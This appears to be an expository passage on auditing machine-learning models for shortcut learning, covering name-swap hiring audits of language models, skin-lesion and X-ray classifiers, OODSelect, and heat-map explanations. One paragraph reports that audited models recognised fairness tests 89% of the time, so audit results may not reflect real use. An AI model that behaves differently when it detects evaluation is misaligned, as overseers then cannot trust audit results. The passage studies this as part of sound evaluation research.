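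Because the rules run automatically, they can also sort training examples into groups without hand labelling, and Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the models. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test of sentence pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, where guessing scores about 50%. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had obtained with hand-labelled groups. The best retraining method differed by task.

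They also repeated the removal edits on retrained versions of BERT. The four methods they checked this way reduced the average shift by 52 to 62%, so much of the reliance remained. For sentiment, where the test had confirmed none of the rules, retraining on the unconfirmed rules barely changed accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

### Swapping names

In tests of large language models, the edit can be as small as a name. Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in whether the name is common among Black or White Americans. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this method to test 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of applications for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The models were asked whether each applicant should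 get a telephone interview and answered "yes" or "no".

| Model | "Yes" to White name only | "Yes" to Black name only | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |

The gap is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names. None of the 13 later models did so significantly, and nine of them significantly favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from changes in how companies adjust models after their main training. That may be right, but the comparison includes only one older model.

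The last column shows that GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini, which had no significant racial gap, gave different answers to otherwise identical applicants more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The names may have affected individual decisions in both directions, or the models may be unstable and give different answers even to the same application. Gao and colleagues used the setting meant to make answers repeatable, but it does not guarantee that they are. Submitting the same application twice would measure the instability, and swapping one White name for another would serve as the neutral edit.

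In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about job applications, loans and emergency patients, using 12 basic profiles for each domain and 40 pairs of names that signalled race and gender. The models scored the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in fours. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. As one of their controls, they planted artificial biases in the emergency-care rankings to check that the audit could detect them. It measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but measured one of 0.10 as 0.08 with a confidence interval that included zero, so the audit could have missed a small bias.

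When four candidates had identical profiles and differed only in race, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties on race may not reflect fairness. When asked the purpose of these requests, the models described them as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the racial comparison among profiles of varying quality, and the models then mentioned such a test only 2% of the time. If a model recognises an audit, the results may not show how it behaves in real use.

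The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 places on average. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was uncertain. An auditor should therefore rotate the order.

One of their checks shows why pairs must be complete. Rewording the instructions seemed to change the racial gap by 0.32, but the Black and White names in that check were on different applications. When the same applications carried both Black and White names, the change was 0.01.

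Name audits have produced conflicting results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment that found higher scores for women's names and lower ones for Black men's, and a study of Indian interview transcripts in which changing names had no significant effect. The models, applications and wording all varied, so finding no name effect in one hiring system is weak evidence that another has none.

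### How an edit can mislead

Generative models can make subtler edits than pasting, but they introduce artefacts of their own. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists look for, so they could produce two versions of a lesion meant to differ in one feature. At first, about 80% of the images in one test had overall colours outside the normal range for real photographs, so a classifier that reacted to the strange colours would have seemed to react to the feature. A correction reduced the share of such images to between 7 and 13%.

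Rahman and colleagues also ran the audit on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which had nothing real to learn about melanoma. These classifiers also gave statistically significant responses, so significance alone is not enough to show that a classifier has learned something real. With the scores on a common scale, the melanoma classifiers' response to increased pigmentation was about four times as large as that of the shuffled-label classifiers, which is much better evidence of real learning.

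An edit can also change the correct answer. A person who checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits found that 94 kept the label, including 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. Typical failures softened a sentence, for example from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and BERT's probability of contradiction correctly fell by 80 points on each, the average would fall by 8 points even if BERT used no shortcut, which is as large as the whole effect for negation words. The five failures among the sentence pairs were borderline cases, so the true distortion is probably smaller. Changed labels also can't easily explain the three rules that affected only BERT, because RoBERTa was tested on the same edits, and a changed meaning should have affected its predictions too.

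Pasting in a ruler can be similarly misleading, because its marks show the size of the lesion, which may be a legitimate sign of cancer. If the ruler has the wrong scale and makes a small mole look large, the classifier may be responding to the mole's apparent size rather than to the presence of a ruler. The auditor should match the scale to the photograph and try a ruler without readable marks.

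Some features can't be changed separately. When Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation, a separate model measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation but 7.2 in blue-white veil, another sign of melanoma. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names suggest social class as well as race, so changing a name changes both. UNMASK simultaneously removes all the listed patterns that occur in an example, so its shifts are upper limits for any one pattern. In these cases the auditor can report the effect of the edit, but can't assign it to one feature.

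Edits that overlap can still be useful if the auditor tests them on models known to rely on a particular feature. Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a single feature and checked whether the audit identified it. Their first attempt failed for blue-white veil. The training images meant to differ in veil differed far more in blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learnt the wrong feature. After they matched the training images on the other features, the audit identified the right one for all 16 classifiers, which covered four features. They repeated the test with labels from another model and confirmed the results for three of the four features, but had too few images to test the fourth.

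Finally, changing one feature at a time can miss a shortcut that involves several. Suppose a classifier calls a lesion malignant if the photograph contains either a ruler or surgical ink. If a photograph has both, erasing only one doesn't change the result. Another classifier might call a lesion malignant only if both are present, and then adding a ruler to photographs with neither would not change the result. In UNMASK, removing interjections from online comments, together with any other listed patterns, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

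The remedy is to make four versions of each photograph and calculate

f(both) − f(ruler) − f(ink) + f(neither),

which is zero if the two effects simply add up. With invented scores of 0.9 for both, 0.2 for either alone and 0.1 for neither, the result is 0.6, so most of the effect comes from the combination. Ten features make 45 pairs, each needing its own set of edits, so it is sensible to begin with forbidden features that often appear together in the clinics' photographs.

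## Testing subgroups and new sites

Editing photographs shows whether a ruler changes the classifier's output, but not how many patients the classifier will misclassify. That number also depends on how often rulers and cancers occur together at the clinic. An auditor can estimate it by testing the classifier on unedited photographs, either sorted into groups (a stratified test) or collected at clinics that supplied no training data (a shifted test).

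Suppose the developer of the invented skin-lesion classifier tests it on 2,000 held-out photographs and gets these results.

| Group | Photographs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Malignant, no ruler | 160 | 96 | 60% |
| Benign, ruler | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| Benign, no ruler | 1,440 | 1,404 | 97.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92% |

The average looks good because only 320 photographs, 16% of the test, contradict the link between rulers and cancer. If the classifier got all of them wrong, it would still score 82%, slightly better than a program that calls every lesion benign.

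The classifier does worst on cancers without a ruler, finding 60% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 68%. The specification requires a lower limit of at least 75% in every group, so the classifier fails, since even the upper limit for this group is below 75%. It would have passed if the specification had applied the same requirement only to all cancers together, because it found 324 of 400 (81%), with a lower limit of about 77%.

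A low score in one group doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the attribute that defines the group. The classifier raises a false alarm on 30% of benign lesions photographed with a ruler and 2.5% of those photographed without one, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. When the developer pasted rulers into photographs of benign lesions, the false-alarm rate rose by only 20 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from the lesions themselves, since doctors measure the ones that look suspicious.

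An auditor who checks many groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the test has 25 photographs per group, the worst group will typically score about 64%. It makes sense to start with the attributes that the specification forbids, and to check a surprising result in any other group on fresh photographs.

### What a clinic without rulers would see

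Overall accuracy is the sum over groups of each group's share of the photographs multiplied by the accuracy in that group. A clinic with other habits has different shares. Assume that a fifth of its lesions are malignant, as before, and that the accuracy within each group stays the same. If the clinic never uses rulers, its accuracy is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 90%.

The next table applies the same method to 1,000 patients at three clinics.

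| Clinic | Accuracy | Cancers missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in the test | 92% | 38 | 42 |
| No rulers | 90% | 80 | 20 |
| Ruler beside every lesion | 75% | 10 | 240 |

The clinic that measures everything would soon notice the 240 false alarms. The clinic without rulers might not notice that its missed cancers have more than doubled, because accuracy drops by only 2 points and false alarms decrease. Missed cancers also take longer to discover, since a patient whose mole the classifier labels benign may not get a biopsy.

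The estimate of 80 missed cancers may be too high. Doctors at the first clinic left those 160 cancers unmeasured, presumably because many looked harmless, but the clinic without rulers also sees obvious cancers. The developer can check this by erasing the rulers from the images of the 240 measured cancers and counting how many the classifier still finds.

### Tumours of the same grade

The attribute that defines the groups can also be medical. Pathologists would like to predict from a microscope image whether a tumour has a particular mutation, which normally takes a molecular test. A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas, examined networks trained to do this. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from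 breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Many models were highly accurate overall but substantially less accurate within groups of similar tumours, such as high-grade breast cancers.

Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have this instability and half of them have a BRAF mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800 (invented figures). A network that detected only the instability would predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.80 across all the tumours, but 0.5 within each group. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* reports that the models' performance also often depended on tumour grade and the overall number of mutations.

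The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assess. For certain tasks the networks' accuracy was just over 80%, while the grade alone gave about 75%. So the networks added perhaps 5 percentage points to the accuracy a hospital could already get from the grade. Such comparisons take little work, and a developer should make them for every allowed attribute that the clinic already records.

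A fall in accuracy within a stratum can have causes other than a shortcut, which makes it weaker evidence of one. Tumours of the same grade look more alike, so the task becomes harder for any model. If a mutation raises the grade, the grade is part of the mutation's visible effect, and comparing only tumours of equal grade ignores legitimate evidence. A fall to 0.5 would be much harder to explain in these ways.

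Whether this reliance matters depends on how the model is used. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer* lists confounding by subtype and grade among the main limitations of predicting a tumour's mutation burden from slides. According to the review, the most plausible near-term use is deciding which patients should get a genomic test first. A model that relied partly on grade could do this reasonably well, but it could not replace the test, because it would tend to be wrong about patients whose tumours don't follow the usual pattern.

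### Groups that nobody recorded

These tests work only if someone has recorded the ruler or the grade. Slice discovery methods search for failing groups, or slices, without such records, although they still need the correct diagnosis for every test photograph. A typical method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the test photographs and mark its errors.
2. Use a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that photographs that look alike get similar lists.
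3. Form groups of similar photographs on which the model is often wrong.
4. Show each group to a person, who guesses what the photographs have in common.

In the invented test, 48 of the 84 false alarms contain a ruler, compared with a tenth of all benign lesions. Someone who looked through the false alarms would probably notice the rulers. The pattern in the missed cancers is harder to spot, because 64 of the 76 have no ruler and people don't easily notice what is absent.

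*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports a study of how people interpret these groups. Different users who saw the same slice formed different hypotheses. Even when a description matched most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched. In the invented data, "benign lesion with a ruler" fits 48 false alarms but also 112 photographs that the classifier got right. "Pale skin" might fit nearly every photograph in a slice because it fits nearly every photograph in the test.

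The fourth step therefore produces a hypothesis, which the auditor still has to test by collecting new photographs that fit the description and others that don't, then comparing the model's error rates on the two groups. The photographs must be new because the method selects the slice for its errors, so the error rate inside it will look high even if the description is wrong.

### Three hospital systems

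Testing at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured the AUC on images the models had not seen.

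| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The combined score is higher than either hospital's score because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%).

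If every X-ray with pneumonia in the combined collection is paired with every X-ray without it, 73% of the pairs have the pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A program that only recognised the hospital would rank all of these pairs correctly. It would have to guess on the 25% of pairs where both X-rays come from the same hospital, and it would get the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC would be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and measured 0.861. Networks could recognise the hospital, since one trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both NIH and Mount Sinai.

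A doctor at Mount Sinai gains nothing from this ability, because all her patients are there. She needs the scores for single hospitals, so an auditor who has data from several sites should always report each site's scores separately.

At Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, well below 0.931 but still the highest of the three. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the three networks may not differ there. On this evidence, pooling the hospitals inflated the score on the developer's own test far more than it harmed the network's performance elsewhere.

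To isolate the cause, the researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the network did better on new images from the two hospitals combined, but no better on images from Indiana.

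Two years later, many COVID-19 classifiers were trained on data with the most extreme form of the same fault. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a data set with 408 positive X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications and websites, and negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

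The researchers expected the Spanish X-rays to make better training data, because the positive and negative ones came from the same region. But networks trained on them also did well on familiar images and badly on the other data set. The negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times, which apparently left enough differences for the networks to use.

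A drop in performance at a new site can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler networks had the same drop, so network size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when only X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. They also swapped the letters marking the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images, which changed the networks' output more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

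Later researchers tested collections of this kind for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed no such difference. This rules out those two shortcuts in the three collections, but not the many other possible ones.

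### Accuracy on the line

Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues each tested a handful of networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models in *Accuracy on the Line*. More reassuringly, they found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data were usually also more accurate on new data. The correlation held across different model designs, amounts of training data and training lengths, for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife-camera pictures. It was weaker in some cases, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

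Some researchers take this pattern as evidence that shortcuts are rare in practice. Shortcuts fail on new data, so if models differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, the models that did best on familiar data should do worst on new data, and usually they don't.

A correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data describes how the models compare with each other, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they all lose. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data and 50%, 55% and 60% on new data. The correlation is perfect, although every model has lost 30 percentage points, and all three might rely on the same shortcut.

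The other weak point is that the new data may contain the same spurious correlation as the old. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues, who call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in its training data still does well on the benchmark's new data. Such a benchmark can't be used to distinguish models that avoid shortcuts from models that rely on them. The researchers recommend giving priority to benchmarks where accuracy on the line fails. That is good advice for comparing methods of removing shortcuts, but benchmarks chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, because they are selected for cases in which shortcuts do harm.

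Like shortcuts, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this combination can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### OODSelect

Averaging over the new data can hide a shortcut, just as it can with familiar data. As an invented example, suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar X-rays, and a new hospital has two kinds of X-ray.

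| Model's accuracy on familiar data | First kind (60% of new images) | Second kind (40%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| 85% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 66% | 80% | 72% |

The model that is best on familiar data is also the best at the new hospital overall, but it is the worst on most of the new images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in existing benchmarks with an algorithm called OODSelect:

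1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data. For chest X-rays there were 1,800.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out familiar data, and record which of the new images it gets right.
3. Choose a number S, and search for the S new images on which the correlation between the models' familiar and new accuracy is lowest.
4. Calculate the correlation on those images again, with models that played no part in the search.

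Nobody could try every possible set of 55,000 X-rays out of 71,433. The algorithm therefore gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(a, b(s)) + λ (S − Σ s_j)².

Here a lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, and b(s) lists their accuracies on the weighted selection of new images. The second term is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to S. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers convert the accuracies to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

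The X-ray models were trained on four public collections and tested on new images from a fifth, recorded at a single institution. Across all 71,433 new images, the paper reports a correlation of 0.86 between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones. For a selected subset of 55,000 images, it reports −0.60. The appendix gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for the same subset, and 0.85 for the whole set. The correlation was −0.83 for a subset of 50,000 images and about zero for one of 60,000.

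Because the algorithm chose these images for their negative correlation, Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls. Random subsets of 55,000 images kept a correlation of 0.84, so the smaller sample doesn't cause the reversal. The 55,000 images that models most often got wrong also gave 0.84, so the selected images are not merely the difficult ones. The final correlations come from models that the search had not used, so the subset can't just reflect the quirks of particular models. When those models had a different kind of architecture, the correlation on the X-rays weakened but stayed negative.

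The better models may have called more X-rays abnormal, but this can't be the main reason for the negative correlation. It would make them do worse on healthy patients, and the algorithm could then get a negative correlation by selecting those patients' X-rays. However, 39% of the selected X-rays had no abnormal finding, almost the same as the 38% in the whole set.

The controls test new models on the same images. The researchers chose the X-rays by looking at which models got them right, so a hospital can't tell in advance whether its next patient belongs to the subset unless someone finds out what the images have in common. The researchers state that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. One piece of evidence is that a category of pleural findings appeared in 68% of the selected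 images, compared with 61% overall. This difference is small for a subset that contains most of the data. A more direct test would be to calculate the correlation on every X-ray with a pleural finding, whether or not the algorithm selected it.

The effect also varies greatly between benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table shows the largest subset with a reversal, which the researchers define as a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the models follow a straight line, and a few extreme models can dominate it. The rank (Spearman) correlation uses only the order of the models.

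| New data | Images or texts selected | Pearson, all | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
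| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the models had trained on all but the sketches. The algorithm found only 250 sketches with a negative Pearson correlation, and the rank correlation on those was positive. The same happened for one of the two hospitals with tissue images. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations do not change their conclusions, which is fair for the X-rays and the online comments but not for the sketches or that hospital's images.

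Press accounts made the result sound stronger. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range corresponds to the subsets for PACS and the chest X-rays. But a correlation of −0.46 means only that models with better average performance tended to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions, not that the best model was the worst. For PACS, the rank correlation has the opposite sign. Jarvis also describes models trained at one hospital and tested at another, but the X-ray models were trained on four collections from different hospital systems.

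A correlation also doesn't show how much worse the better models were. In the invented table, the correlation on the first kind of image is −1, yet the best and worst models differ by only 4 points. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the conference version they say more cautiously that it "can be".

The result is still a good argument against treating accuracy on the line as evidence that shortcuts are rare, since the pattern can hold overall even when it reverses on most of the images. The method is less directly useful to someone with a single finished classifier, because it compares many models. The developer of one skin-lesion classifier can instead compare its accuracy between groups, as in the test with 2,000 photographs.

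### New data with the old shortcut

A model can also do well at a new site because the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both of their data sets. A correlation between either of these and COVID-19 could therefore raise a classifier's score on both. Differences in how patients were positioned also correlated with the diagnosis in both sets. Some of the performance that the classifiers kept on the Spanish data may thus have come from shortcuts, and the researchers warn that external testing alone may not detect a model that relies on them.

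In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested how well new data reveal known shortcuts. They studied models trained on the SQuAD data set to answer questions by marking words in a passage. Earlier research had documented five shortcuts for this task, including choosing text near words from the question and choosing a name or date of the type the question asks for.

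For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and measured how much each model's accuracy fell from the first set to the second. They used these drops to rank the models by reliance on shortcuts. They then ranked the same models by accuracy on five other data sets commonly used as out-of-distribution tests, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models in the same order.

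| Ranking by accuracy on | τ with the ranking by shortcuts | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (familiar data) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 54% |

Three of the five data sets were slightly better guides than the familiar data, and the other two were much worse. NaturalQuestions did little better than chance at ranking pairs of models. Even a high τ did not guarantee that the top-scoring model was the most robust. The model with the best score on NewsQA could rely on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the most robust model. The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD, because its accuracy ranking and the shortcut ranking come from the same validation questions.

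The researchers then trained a new model on each of the other data sets and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The model trained on SQuAD lost 3.2% of its accuracy, on average, when a shortcut didn't work. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15.3% and 16.2%, about five times as much. The data sets evidently contain the same kinds of shortcut, so a model that relies on one could score well on both its familiar data and a test meant to be independent. TriviaQA was still the best data set for judging how much a model relied on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how useful a data set was for testing and how robust a model it produced. Their study covers one task and only shortcuts already described.

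Some shortcuts exist at every site. Stanford HAI describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. Hospitals everywhere use this treatment, so a model that detected tubes could do well at new hospitals too. But it would fail on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, who are the ones who need it. To find this shortcut, an auditor has to compare the model's accuracy on collapsed lungs with and without a tube. This requires a record of which X-rays show tubes, but no data from a new hospital.

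The ruler is easier to test, because clinics differ in which lesions they measure. If the developer of the invented classifier tested it at a second clinic that also measured mainly suspicious lesions, it could score 92% there too by relying on the ruler, just as Clever Hans could answer a new questioner who knew the answer. Before collecting test images, the developer should have someone count the rulers beside a few hundred benign and malignant lesions at each candidate clinic, and include at least one clinic where rulers appear beside about the same proportion of each.

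## Checking explanations of the model's decisions

Explanation methods start from the model's decisions, so they can point to possible shortcuts that nobody has thought of. By contrast, a developer can count or erase rulers only after someone has suspected that they matter. Many explanation methods produce a heat map, which colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the output.

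### How a heat map divides the score

One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output score f(x) among the pixels so that the shares R_p add up to it:

Σ R_p = f(x).

The method starts with the whole score at the network's output and works backwards. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

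where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit has a share of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2.

Other methods use the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The gradient and relevance propagation can highlight different things. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared them on a network that played the video game Breakout. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's score most.

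Neither method predicts what the model would do with a different picture. In the cow and camel example, a cow in a pasture scores 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the shape, so the background gets 57% of the credit and the shape 43%. But this model follows the background whenever the two conflict, so it would fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Someone who saw 43% of the credit on the shape might expect it to succeed.

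### The tag in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image. They tested both on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

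The researchers then edited the images. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier called it a horse. These edits established that the older classifier relied on the tag, which the heat map had only suggested.

Looking at heat maps one by one works for common shortcuts. If a shortcut appears in a fifth of the images, a random sample of 20 will include it 99% of the time. If it appears in 1%, like surgeons' ink in the invented skin-lesion data, 20 images will miss it 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the heat maps automatically:

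1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to those most like it, and divide the linked maps into clusters.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the table of links to judge how many clusters are clearly separate.
5. Have a person look at examples from each cluster.

For the older classifier, this produced four clusters of horse pictures. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they highlighted the tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other.

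The clustering also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The developers had made each image square by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually added plain blue strips of sky, and the network had learnt to use them. The researchers had missed this when inspecting the heat maps by hand. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how cleanly the clusters in each class separate, so an auditor can start with the most suspicious classes.

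*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that clustering works less well when the shortcut is complex or when very few examples contradict it. The examples that contradict a shortcut are often the ones an auditor most needs to find.

### Where, but not what

A heat map that highlights a skin lesion doesn't show whether the classifier used the lesion's border, its colour, or a tint that the camera gave to the whole photograph, because all three are present in the same pixels. The specification for the hypothetical classifier allows it to use the border and colour but forbids it from relying on the camera's tint.

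Delzer and Bender give an example in which a network had to sort photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. Every photograph had a watermark, but it was usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heat maps highlighted the watermark, which might lead an auditor to think that its presence mattered. Since every photograph had one, only the watermark's boldness could help predict the label, so the right test is to change the boldness.

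An auditor can also cluster the contributions of units deeper in the network, which may represent overlapping properties separately. People can't read these contributions as pictures, so someone still has to look at the photographs in each cluster and guess what they have in common.

### Shortcuts that users don't know about

Anyone who looked at the highlighted corner of a horse picture could recognise the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

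The researchers first confirmed which models relied on the planted signal. They added it to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the planted class. If more than 85% switched, they treated the model as relying on the signal. For comparison, they used models where fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The table shows the similarity for the plain gradient and for a variant of it, guided backpropagation. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical.

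| Images | Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but almost as much when it did not. For the dogs, the gradient maps came closer to the ideal when the model did not rely on the tag. An auditor who treated a highlighted tag as proof of reliance could therefore reject a sound model. With the blurred background, all the heat-map methods did poorly at revealing that the model relied on it.

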